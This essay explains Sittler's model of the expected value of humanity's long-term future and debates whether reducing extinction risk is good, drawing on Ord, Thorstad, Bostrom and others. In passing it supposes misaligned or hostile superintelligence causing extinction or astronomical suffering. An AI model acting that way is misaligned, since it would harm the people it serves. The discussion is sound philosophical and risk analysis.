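# Tom Sittler's "The expected value of the long-term future" and whether preventing human extinction is good

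## The essay and the arguments it examined

Tom Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018) is a short paper in moral philosophy about how much humanity's future matters over centuries to billions of years. Several philosophers had argued that shaping that future, or making sure there is one, is the most important thing anyone can do. Sittler, who now publishes as Tom Adamczewski, built a simple mathematical model to identify what those arguments assume. He used it to work out the value of reducing the risk of human extinction, and then examined how that value changes if the future turns out to be bad.

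An example shows why the last question matters. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth, and a rocket could deflect it. Everyone alive has an obvious reason to want the launch, but it also determines whether anyone lives afterwards. If humanity went on for another thousand centuries, with ten billion people in each, there would be ten trillion more lives. Saving humanity would be an enormous gain if most of those lives were good, far beyond the benefit to the people alive at the time, but an enormous loss over the long run if most were so bad that it would have been better never to live them.

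Derek Parfit gave a well-known version of the first half of this thought in 1984, which the philosopher David Thorstad retells at the start of *High risk, low reward*. Parfit compared a war that kills ninety-nine percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second many times worse, although it kills only an additional one percent of the population, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have descended from the survivors. That ranking depends heavily on those later lives being worth having.

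Nobody knows which future humanity would get, so these arguments use expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by probability. If there is an 80% chance of a future worth +100 and a 20% chance of one worth −500, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. Survival can therefore have negative expected value even when a good future is four times as likely as a bad one, if the bad future is bad enough.

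The arguments also depend on a rule for adding up lives, usually the total view. This view ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so adding a good life makes an outcome better and adding a bad life makes it worse. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, explains that on this view creating someone who has fifty happy years is just as good as giving fifty more happy years to a person who already exists. Lewis calls the assumption crucial to the standard case for reducing existential risk, and adds that many people reject it.

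### What the earlier authors wanted to prioritise

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), used it for any risk that could either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut down its potential. The definition is wider than extinction risk, which is just the probability that humanity dies out, usually given per century. Bostrom sorted the disasters into four classes:

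- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, for instance through an engineered virus or a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals.
- **Crunches** leave humans alive but stop them for good from developing into something beyond present humanity.
- **Shrieks** let that development happen, but only within a narrow band of what would be possible and desirable, as under a repressive world government.
- **Whimpers** are slow: an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people now value.

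Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule does not rank okay outcomes against one another.

In a passage on the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, Bostrom also conceded that if it really were better not to exist, people's collective decision to stop reproducing should not count as an existential disaster. The definition of a bang therefore rests on the implicit assumption that existing is no worse than not existing.

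A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered how much extinction would destroy. Sittler quotes his estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could hold 10²³ biological humans, more than ten trillion times the number alive today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill summarise Bostrom's conclusion that total utilitarianism implies people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space.

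Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argues more broadly that what matters most, in expectation and from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the general path along which humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasons that because humanity may survive that long, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He adds that some available actions would shift humanity's path by amounts that are not ridiculously small, and concludes that those shifts matter more than anything else. "Humanity" here includes any valuable successors, and "matters" refers only to good and bad consequences.

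The argument that a long future would be astronomically valuable assumes that it would be good on the whole. Beckstead includes this assumption in the title of a section on how valuable the far future is "assuming it goes well".

Beckstead lists three ways of acting on the far future: the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds, the reduction of existential risk, and what he calls trajectory changes, which are lasting changes to the future's path. Sittler reports that Beckstead does not strongly favor any of them. This may slightly understate Beckstead's preference, since another section title in his dissertation gives the upshot of the discussion as "focus on trajectory changes", not "minimize existential risk".

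David Althaus and Lukas Gloor challenged the optimism directly in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering. They objected that people discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, when survival need not lead to utopia. Space colonisation, whether by humans or by misaligned artificial intelligence, might produce suffering on an astronomical scale, and they called risks of this kind s-risks. They thought these risks were neglected enough to be a plausible priority for many different value systems, and they advised working to improve the quality of the future instead of focusing exclusively on ensuring that there will be one.

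These recommendations can conflict. A programme that makes extinction less likely and changes nothing else fits Maxipok, but in Althaus and Gloor's view, whether it helps depends on what the survivors do.

### How the essay came about

Sittler developed his model of extinction from one in an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Toby Ord, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). In Ord's simple model, reducing existential risk is very valuable but not overwhelmingly so, and Ord used it to show which further assumptions would make the value vast. When a reader of the forum post announcing the essay expressed surprise that it cited no earlier quantitative models, the person who replied said Ord's manuscript was the only one they knew of.

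The bibliographic entry for Adamczewski (2017) dates the essay to 28 December 2017. Sittler revised it in the following weeks, and the manuscripts stamped 2 January and 24 January 2018 have substantially the same text. He seems never to have published it in a journal, but later authors have used it under his newer name, Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, refers to the "Ord-Adamczewski model", and Arvo Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends a model that he credits to Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski.

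### The equation

Sittler starts with a single possible world. At each moment some number of beings are alive in it, and their lives have some average value. Multiply the two, add up the products over all time, and the result is the value of that world's future. To get something easier to handle, he cuts time into periods, for which centuries are convenient, and averages over the possible worlds:

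V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

P(t) is the probability that humanity survives to the end of period t. If the risk of extinction is the same r in every century, P(t) is (1 − r)^t. N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings in period t, given that humanity survives that long. Sittler uses "beings" to include animals as well as people. Q(t) is the expected average moral value of their lives in that period, also given survival. It is positive if life in that period is on average worth having, and negative if the opposite is true. The equation gives later centuries less weight only because humanity may not reach them.

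This example uses invented numbers and sums value over two centuries. One good century-long life has a value of +1, and population is in billions.

| Case | Extinction risk per century | Population, first and second century | Average quality, first and second century | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 10, 20 | +1, +1 | 8 + 12.8 = 20.8 |
| Likelier extinction | 50% | 10, 20 | +1, +1 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
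| No growth | 20% | 10, 10 | +1, +1 | 8 + 6.4 = 14.4 |
| Bad second century | 20% | 10, 20 | +1, −1 | 8 − 12.8 = −4.8 |

If the extinction risk falls from 20% to 10% in both centuries, V rises from 20.8 to 25.2 in the baseline case. In the case with the bad second century, V falls from −4.8 to −7.2, because humanity is more likely to reach the century in which most lives are bad. The two cases differ only in the sign of Q in the second century.

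Three of the rows correspond to different outcomes that the phrase "existential risk" groups together. Humanity can die out (low P(t)), stay small, for example by never spreading into space (low N(t)), or live badly, for example under a totalitarian world regime that never falls (low or negative Q(t)). Sittler complains that the phrase combines many substantive assumptions in one term, and he uses "extinction risk" wherever he means P(t) alone.

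The complaint has some basis in how people use the term "existential risk". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds that writers more often use it to mean extinction alone than Bostrom's wider category. A reader who confuses the two meanings may take an argument for avoiding every kind of ruined future as an argument for survival as such.

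The simple equation multiplies averages together, which is valid only if the quantities are uncorrelated. Sittler therefore assumes that population before extinction does not depend on when extinction comes, and that population and quality of life are independent across possible worlds. A commenter on the forum post, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) and had read a version from 30 December, questioned this part of the derivation on the grounds that average quality should count for more in a larger world, since more beings live there.

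The error can be large. For example, two worlds might be equally likely, one with 100 billion beings at quality −1 and the other with 10 billion at +1. The true expected value is the average of −100 billion and +10 billion, or −45 billion. The equation gives zero, because it multiplies the average population of 55 billion by the average quality of zero. It leaves out the covariance of population and quality, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. It therefore understates V if big futures tend to be good and overstates V if they tend to be bad.

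Sittler grants that the assumption may well fail. Advanced technology probably allows larger populations and also lets those who control it improve their own lives. He therefore expects population and quality of life to rise together to the extent that most future beings share in the technology, which is a substantial condition. For anyone who wants to drop the independence assumptions, he suggests a computer simulation, because the algebra would become unmanageable.

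### What the essay leaves out

Sittler describes his standpoint as totalist, consequentialist and welfarist, meaning that he adopts the total view, judges actions by their outcomes, and takes well-being to be what makes outcomes good or bad. He does not defend these assumptions or compare them with rival moral theories. Beckstead gives two chapters of his dissertation to objections from population ethics, including the view that extra people count for less than people who will exist anyway. A reader who holds such a view can accept all of Sittler's algebra and still put a different value on preventing extinction. Welfarism matters less to the mathematics because, as the commenter on the forum post observed, Q(t) could just as well stand for how free or virtuous people are.

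The essay does not mention artificial intelligence, although Bostrom had written about it, as had Althaus and Gloor. The same commenter noted the omission, but doubted that AI belonged under extinction, since AI systems might go on to create sentient beings of their own. Later authors addressed both AI and the comparison of moral theories.

Sittler calls the view that the future will be good on balance "future-optimism", and the view that it will be bad on balance "future-pessimism". He does not put a probability on the future being good, and he treats the choice between them as a guess that people may have to make on very little evidence. All his calculations about extinction risk assume future-optimism.

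## How much preventing extinction is worth if the future is good

Assume that life in every future century is worth having. People who then argue informally for reducing extinction risk often rely on a one-line model. Sittler, following Ord, calls it the trivial model:

V = (1 − R) × A

A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential, and R is the total risk that it dies out first. If A is large enough, almost any reduction in R outweighs everything else. For example, if A is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) good lives, lowering R by one in a million is worth a billion lives.

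Sittler rejects this model because nobody has a good sense of either A or R. A depends on an all-or-nothing definition of success, so a civilisation that flourishes for a thousand centuries and then dies out counts for zero. R covers every danger between now and success, and it is even harder to estimate how much any project today would change R. Careless readers may even substitute this century's risk for R, which wrongly assumes that surviving the next hundred years guarantees success.

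### Why halving the risk adds half a century

Sittler counts expected centuries instead. Let r₁ be the risk of extinction this century and r the risk in each later one. Humanity reaches the end of century t with probability (1 − r₁)(1 − r)^(t−1). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected duration D, the average number of further centuries that civilisation lasts:

D = (1 − r₁) × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = (1 − r₁)/r

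If the risk is always 50%, D is one century. If it is always 1%, D is 99 centuries, half of which comes from the first 69 centuries. Unless r is extremely low, the long-term future in this model lasts thousands to millions of years, not billions.

Under this formula, the case for action seems strong when the risk is low. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries, which is one century at r = 1% but only two years at r = 50%. Sittler exaggerates the contrast when he writes that halving this century's risk adds one century at r = 50% and fifty centuries at r = 1%. Both figures are correct only for a cut of 50 percentage points, which is impossible when the whole risk is 1%.

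Ord's point is that a percentage point becomes much harder to remove when few remain. It may therefore be more realistic to assume that a given effort cuts the risk by some fraction f of its present level. With the same starting risk r in every century, this gives the central result of the model:

D = [1 − r(1 − f)]/r = 1/r − 1 + f

The gain is f centuries, whatever r is. The table shows why for a halving of the risk, f = 0.5.

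| Risk per century | Added chance of surviving this century | Expected centuries if humanity survives it, including this one | Gain in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5 points | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 100 | 0.5 |

When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but less future to gain, and when it is low, the opposite holds. Even removing this century's risk completely adds just one century. Halving it adds half a century of civilisation. That is still a very large benefit, but Ord thinks it is roughly in proportion to the difficulty of halving the risk, which might mean giving up new technologies or living with much heavier surveillance.

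### Falling risk and lasting cuts

Sittler describes two ways to get a much larger figure. One is for the risk to fall later, so that surviving now opens up a longer future. Suppose it stays at 10% for ten centuries and then drops to 0.1% for good. Humanity has about a 35% chance of getting through those ten centuries, and can then expect another 999. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 90% to 95%, which scales up the whole expected future in the same proportion, from about 354 centuries to about 374. The gain is about 20 centuries, roughly forty times the gain under constant risk. (Sittler's totals are about three centuries lower because of a slip in an exponent, which barely affects the gain.)

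The other possibility is that people today cut the risk by a fraction f in every century, not just their own. The expected duration is then 1/(r(1 − f)) − 1 centuries, so at r = 10% a permanent halving of the risk raises it from 9 centuries to 19. Ord suggests that some measures could have lasting effects, such as stable institutions for dealing with new risks, or lessons from nuclear arms control that carry over to later weapons.

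Thorstad doubts that institutions founded now, or their descendants, will still be reducing risk in millions of years. He also says the gain may be modest even if they are. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut adds only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut adds 45 centuries.

Whether extinction risk is likely to fall by itself depends on where it comes from. On the "few causes" view, one of two that Sittler contrasts, a handful of dangers such as major wars and pandemics account for most of the risk, and long survival is strong evidence that people have dealt with them. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk per century is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. Humanity would have about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty centuries at the higher rate and about a 99.5% chance at the lower rate. Anyone alive after fifty centuries could therefore be over 99% confident in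 the lower rate, and would estimate the next century's risk at about 0.06%, down from about 5% at the start.

Bostrom has a rival view, in which inventing technologies is like drawing balls from an urn. So far every ball has been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would very probably end civilisation. If the urn never runs out, learning to live with old inventions gives no protection against the next one. Even a constant risk of one in a million per century would then leave only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for a billion years.

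If the urn of possible technologies is finite, humanity could reach technological maturity, having developed and survived every major feasible technology. That may still be unlikely, because if 500 of those technologies each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be below 1%. Sittler also allows that risk could rise, for instance if every civilisation eventually discovers weapons that no defence can stop.

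### Population growth

So far the population has stayed constant. If it grows, later centuries count for more, which can offset the chance of never reaching them. Sittler works out the case where the two cancel exactly. At a risk of 10% per century, this takes growth of only about 11% per century. Each century then contributes the same expected number of people, and removing this century's risk entirely adds, over n centuries,

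n × r₁ × N(1)/(1 − r)

where N(1) is the present population. With n = 15 and both risks at 10%, this comes to 5/3 of a century at present population, so halving the risk adds 5/6 of a century. The essay prints 25/3. It leaves out the factor r₁ = 0.1 when it puts in the numbers, so the result is ten times too large, and its 6.3 trillion extra life-years should be about 630 billion.

The error affects the argument because Sittler uses the example to claim that growth Earth alone could sustain, to about 4.9 times today's population, may be enough to make reducing extinction risk a top priority. Over the same fifteen centuries without growth, halving the risk adds 0.4 of a century. Growth roughly doubles that gain, whereas the printed figure implies a twentyfold increase. To reach 25/3, growth would have to continue for 150 centuries, to some seven million times today's population, which would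 require settling space. Sittler has since said that his extensions of Ord's model were not worth putting into mathematics.

### Why high estimates of risk can weaken the case

In the constant-risk model, the value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. *High risk, low reward* extends the model to futures in which each century is better than the last, where a higher risk makes mitigation less valuable. This is awkward for people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

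Let v be the value of the present century and r the risk of extinction in each century. If the value of later centuries grows linearly, so that the Nth is worth N times v, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f v/r. If it grows quadratically, so that the Nth is worth N² times v, the same cut is worth f v(2 − r)/r². The table gives the value of a 10% cut, in multiples of v.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
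|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | about 5 million |

With quadratic growth, someone who estimates the risk at 20% should value the cut about ten thousand times less than someone who estimates it at 0.2%. Growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is very unlikely to reach if the risk stays high.

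These formulas use the same risk r for this century and every later one, but only the later risk lowers the value of reducing risk now. If this century's risk is r₁ instead, and there is no growth, cutting it by a fraction f adds an expected f × r₁/r centuries, so the gain is larger when risk is high now and low later. For example, if the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk would add an expected hundred centuries.

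### The time of perils, and AI as its possible end

The hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon be very low is known as the time of perils. Thorstad thinks it is the best hope for anyone who wants to combine high present risk with an enormous value for reducing it. In his version the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then drops to a lower level. If V_safe is the value of a future at that lower level, cutting this century's risk by f is worth

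f v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r(1 − r)^(N−1) V_safe

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the dangerous period, and it can never exceed v. Any large gain has to come from the part after the plus sign, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. The table again shows the gain from a 10% cut, in multiples of v, assuming a 20% risk during the dangerous period and no growth in value.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
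|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his table has the correct figure of 16.) Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. Great efforts to survive make sense for the first person, who may have a long life afterwards. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

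A short enough time of perils also reverses the result about high estimates. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the 10% cut is worth 16 centuries under the formula if the present risk is 20%, but only about 2 if it is 2%. A high present risk therefore lowers the value of mitigation only if the danger will last.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period and finds them all too weak:

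- **Growing wisdom.** Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that they do not explain how this would cut the risk by orders of magnitude. Uniting all nations, for instance, would enlarge the constituency of a country with 5% of the world's people by a factor of only twenty.
- **Growing wealth.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls. Thorstad takes this argument seriously, but objects that the model has consumption driving the risk, when the main feared dangers come from technology. It also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally.
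- **Settling space.** Colonies would protect humanity well against asteroids and other natural disasters, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. Thorstad doubts that a few settlements on Mars would stop an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad mentions artificial intelligence only in a footnote. AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. He sets this possibility aside because it raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for one paper. This leaves a large gap in his case against the time of perils, since AI is also one of the main dangers that make people think the present risk is high.

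### A model in yearly steps

Muñoz Morán, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilt the model to measure time in years so that it could represent shorter-lived measures. He combined four paths for risk with five for the growth of value. The risk could stay constant, decline exponentially, or be high during one or two "great filters", dangerous periods that civilisation has to get through. The case with one filter is the time of perils. He also varied persistence, the number of years a measure keeps the risk down.

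In one worked example, the annual risk of extinction is about 0.22% for the first century and 0.01% afterwards. The first century's risk adds up to a one-in-five chance of extinction. (The report says a one-in-five chance of surviving, which is a misprint.) Over a horizon of 10,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world at its present value.

A more realistic measure might remove one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. With constant risk and constant value, this is worth about four hours of the present world, according to Muñoz Morán's results. In a time of perils it is worth about three days, or about 54,600 years if value also grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions. A second dangerous period lowers these time-of-perils figures by just under a fifth. The assumption about growth matters far more here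 than the number of dangerous periods, and there is very little evidence for any particular rate of growth over such a long time.

Making a measure last longer has diminishing returns. If risk and value stay constant, extending a measure from 5 years to 50 makes it more than nine times as valuable, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by less than half. Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures last beyond 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else might have taken the same step later.

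All twenty combinations give a finite value because the risk never falls to zero. In the worked example, the later risk is 0.01% a year, so the chance of surviving another million years is only about 1 in 10⁴³.

### Is constant risk overconfident?

Many critics find such numbers absurd. Beckstead argued that nobody knows enough about the future to put the chance of humanity surviving for a billion years below 1%, yet any constant extinction risk that isn't tiny implies a chance below 1%. Sittler answers that a billion years is ten million centuries, so a very low probability of surviving all of them seems less overconfident.

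*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, starts from the 0.1% annual risk of extinction used in the Stern Review on climate change. This implies a 90% chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, which seems much too low. The critique distinguishes recurring dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from one-off transitions, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. If superintelligence proves impossible, or humanity survives its arrival, the danger need not return every century. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other risks permanently. The author gives a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, but called this a subjective judgement when a reader asked why.

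However, if value doesn't grow over time, uncertainty about the rate does not by itself make mitigation more valuable. Halving this century's risk adds half a century whether the constant rate is 20% or 0.2%, so it adds the same for someone who doesn't know which is right. A large gain would require risk to be high now and low later in the same possible world. If value grows linearly, though, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at the higher rate and 50v at the lower, so someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should value it at about 25v.

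Thorstad points out that people think the present risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and that future technology will probably be even more powerful. In reply to readers, he conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would, on many assumptions, give mitigation astronomical value. But he thinks the hypothesis starts out very improbable, because it requires that the risk, which has been rising, fall almost to zero and stay there forever. So in his view, anyone who gives it even a small probability needs to argue for it.

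In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied to a related paper in which Thorstad criticises estimates of the value of reducing risk. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, perhaps through advanced AI, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one catastrophe, avoids all the others until risk is near zero. Together, these probabilities lower the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of only a hundred, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. A reader objected that this changes the case for reducing risk by making it depend on a technology powerful enough to eliminate every other danger.

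Thorstad's table shows how much the value of the 10% cut in risk depends on the probability that the danger is temporary. If there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% per century after two dangerous centuries, and it otherwise stays at 20% forever, the cut is worth about 16 centuries. If that chance is one in 100,000, the cut is worth about 0.1 of a century. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the smaller chance would also be enough to make the cut valuable, but only for someone willing to let tiny probabilities of vast gains decide what to do.

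## The essay's case on whether the future would be good

Every gain in the previous section depends on Q(t), the average quality of life, being positive. If extinction risk, population N and quality Q stay the same from century to century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f centuries to the expected future and changes its value by f × N × Q. With ten billion people, halving the risk is worth five billion good century-long lives if Q is +1, and does equal harm if Q is −1. Assumptions that make the gain larger also make the possible harm larger. For example, if risk falls sharply after ten centuries, halving this century's risk adds about 20 expected centuries instead of half a century, which is far worse if life in them is bad.

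Future-optimism in Sittler's sense only requires Q(t) to be positive in the periods that matter, so an optimist can still expect a few bad centuries. If extinction risk eventually becomes very low, the periods that matter are the distant ones, because they contain most of the expected lives. Sittler cites the philosopher James Lenman for the view that nobody can have a consistent influence on times so remote. If that is right, people can't improve the distant future and can only guess whether it will be good, then make extinction less or more likely accordingly.

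### Whose lives would be bad

To get beyond a bare guess, Sittler asks who would be living the bad lives and who could put a stop to them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The beings who control the future will probably have good lives. If their lives became inescapably bad, they could end them, or at least make sure they had no descendants.
2. Lives not worth living would therefore have to be those of powerless beings, who lack sufficient control over their own lives.
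3. If those in control are altruistic, knowledgeable and technologically advanced, they will probably remove many sources of suffering and create no new ones unnecessarily.
4. If they are selfish, the suffering of powerless beings gives them no reason to change anything.
5. So whether the future is good depends largely on whether it contains many powerless beings, and on what those in control value.

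Sittler admits that altruism and selfishness come in degrees and says he uses the extremes to focus the discussion. He also sees a weakness in step 1, since a survival instinct might bias people toward staying alive when their lives are no longer worth living.

The longest comment under Sittler's forum post disputes the word "bias". It is by the Foundational Research Institute employee who questioned the derivation of the equation. He refers to *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017) as his own blog post, which identifies him as Caspar Oesterheld. He asks why a wish to go on living should count as a bias, when it could be evidence that the life is good. Sittler would need a further argument to call it a bias, perhaps that people cling to the status quo. Step 1 is stronger than Sittler claims if the wish to live is good evidence, but otherwise even powerful people could go on living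 bad lives.

Oesterheld's more damaging objection concerns step 3. People can be altruistic without judging actions by their consequences. Some libertarians, he suggests, might think it wrong to interfere in the economy even if companies began creating slaves. People who do judge actions by their consequences may still ignore the effects on some beings. Economists, for example, tend to be consequentialists but rarely consider animal welfare. Step 3 therefore requires much more than ordinary altruism, because rulers must care about everything that can suffer and be willing to act on that concern.

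### The evidence from people and animals

Sittler looks to the past for an idea of how much powerless beings might suffer. He draws on the psychologist Steven Pinker's history of violence, which documents the subjection of women, the torture of petty criminals and the burning of witches. In the United States, children had no legal protection against physical abuse until the second half of the nineteenth century. This history also shows that moral concern can expand, since it now generally covers all humans.

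The moral circle has not expanded far enough to stop factory farming. Humans killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them from breeds that grow so fast that they suffer lifelong bone and leg disorders. Humans also kill about 80 billion farmed fish a year and catch one to three trillion wild fish, most of which suffocate. Sittler concludes that if such animals continue to outnumber humans several times over, anyone who gives them significant moral weight may have to regard civilisation's survival as an evil.

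The model depends on how many beings are alive at a time, and yearly deaths overstate that number for animals that live only weeks. Even so, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate that three to four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish are alive for every human. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are four farmed animals per person and that each person's life is worth +1. If each animal's life is worth −0.5, Q is (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2, even though every human's life is good. If each is worth −0.1, Q is +0.12. The sign of Q can therefore depend on how bad the animals' lives are and how much weight they get, and Sittler estimates neither.

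Wild animals' suffering is weaker evidence about human values, because people do not directly cause most of it and could not substantially reduce it by consuming differently. Wild animals number in the trillions and routinely face predation, starvation and disease. Whether civilisation makes this better or worse depends on whether their lives are on balance good and whether it spreads ecosystems to other planets, neither of which is known. If their lives are on balance bad, a civilisation that spreads ecosystems does harm, while one that does not spread them probably does good by displacing wild animals. If their lives are on balance good, the reverse is true.

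All this evidence comes from a world in which using animals is profitable. Sittler says people farm chickens partly because they are selfish enough to do it and partly because it produces meat and eggs efficiently. He leaves open whether selfish rulers would find cruelty profitable in the future. Oesterheld thinks animal farming is fairly unlikely to be efficient in the long run, but he suggests the powerful might exploit other beings instead, such as sentient AIs. In that case, the number of future chickens would be a poor guide to the number of future victims, and ending animal farming might not make the future good.

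### When the crowded worlds are the bad ones

The possibility of a very large powerless population also gives force to Oesterheld's objection that average quality should count for more in populous worlds. Ignoring this can even give the expected value the wrong sign, as two equally likely worlds show:

| | Beings | Average quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| World B | 1 | +3 | +3 |
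| Average of the two | 5.5 | +1 | −3.5 |

Multiplying the average population by the average quality gives 5.5 × 1 = +5.5. The true expected value is the average of the totals, (−10 + 3)/2 = −3.5. Someone who relied on the product would therefore work to save a future that is bad in expectation.

The error comes from giving both worlds equal weight when averaging quality, although ten of the eleven possible beings live in World A. Weighting quality by population instead gives (10 × −1 + 1 × 3)/11 = −7/11, and multiplying that by 5.5 gives the correct −3.5.

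Sittler assumes that population and quality are independent, but his own argument about powerless beings gives a reason to doubt this. If selfish rulers use advanced technology to create large numbers of beings for their own purposes, the most populous worlds may be the worst, and the equation will overstate the future's value.

### Lasting conflict

Sittler also briefly considers war, which would fill a significant part of the long-run future only if two or more groups with different values kept fighting for very long periods. He compares this to a war of attrition, a game in which both sides lose resources for as long as they fight and the one that holds out longer takes the prize. In the equilibrium where each side randomises how long it will fight, neither expects a net gain. If the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning it but loses 50 on average by fighting.

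The fighting uses up the whole value of the prize, so both sides would do better to trade. Sittler infers that lasting wars probably come from failures of coordination, and he reaches what he calls the familiar conclusion that people should promote cooperation and geopolitical stability. But the game does not show whether Q would be negative. An expected gain of zero means only that fighting is no better than surrendering at once, and the calculation leaves out anyone who suffers in the war without choosing it.

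Oesterheld would add the Malthusian trap to this category. In such a trap, population grows until most beings have barely enough to survive. This is a problem for step 1 of the main argument, because everyone might control their own life while nobody could stop the competition that made all their lives worse. He notes that some people would consider at least some Malthusian futures good, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*.

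### Leaving the decision to later generations

People who can't tell whether the future will be good may want to postpone deciding whether humanity should continue. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations could learn more and still choose extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes versions of this argument from Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill thought later generations might more realistically choose to shrink the population considerably than to die out.

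Sittler objects that those who suffer are relatively unlikely to be the ones who choose. Selfish descendants who profit from powerless beings would choose to carry on. Altruistic descendants would probably make the future good, which is a reason to want them to exist whether or not they would ever consider stopping. Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by noting that option value requires a future humanity to be both able and motivated to change course. But a humanity wise, powerful and coordinated enough to end a bad future would rarely have let one develop.

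Jan Brauner, who had commented on a draft of Sittler's essay, and Grosse-Holz agree, although they judge reducing extinction risk positive overall. They define the option more narrowly, as later generations' ability to decide, for moral reasons, not to settle space. To use it well, those generations would need better values or a better understanding of the consequences than people have now. They would also have to resist strong economic incentives and coordinate well enough to keep anyone from settling space.

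Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for space settlement. They consider two moral views that someone might reach after ideal reflection. A disvalue-focused view holds that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, while a balanced view also gives weight to happiness.

| View reached after reflection | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers, no option to stop | Good rulers, with the option |
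|---|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 | +100 |

Each view has a probability of 50%, and so does each kind of ruler. If the two are independent, the expected value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, so the option is worth 2.5. The option removes the −10 but not the −100, because indifferent rulers would not use it.

The essay also models these considerations more generally. When the 90% confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units, option value came to 0.07. If the value were normally distributed around zero with the same interval, descendants who stopped every bad future would add about 0.22. The modelled option value is roughly a third of that, which is modest but not negligible.

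How much the option is worth depends on what someone is uncertain about. If they trust future generations to be altruistic and are unsure only which moral view is right, the option is worth a lot, because later reflection could correct a serious mistake. If they mainly fear that future generations won't be altruistic, the option is worth nothing. Sittler's contrast between selfish and altruistic rulers leaves little room for the first case, in which well-meaning people discover they were wrong.

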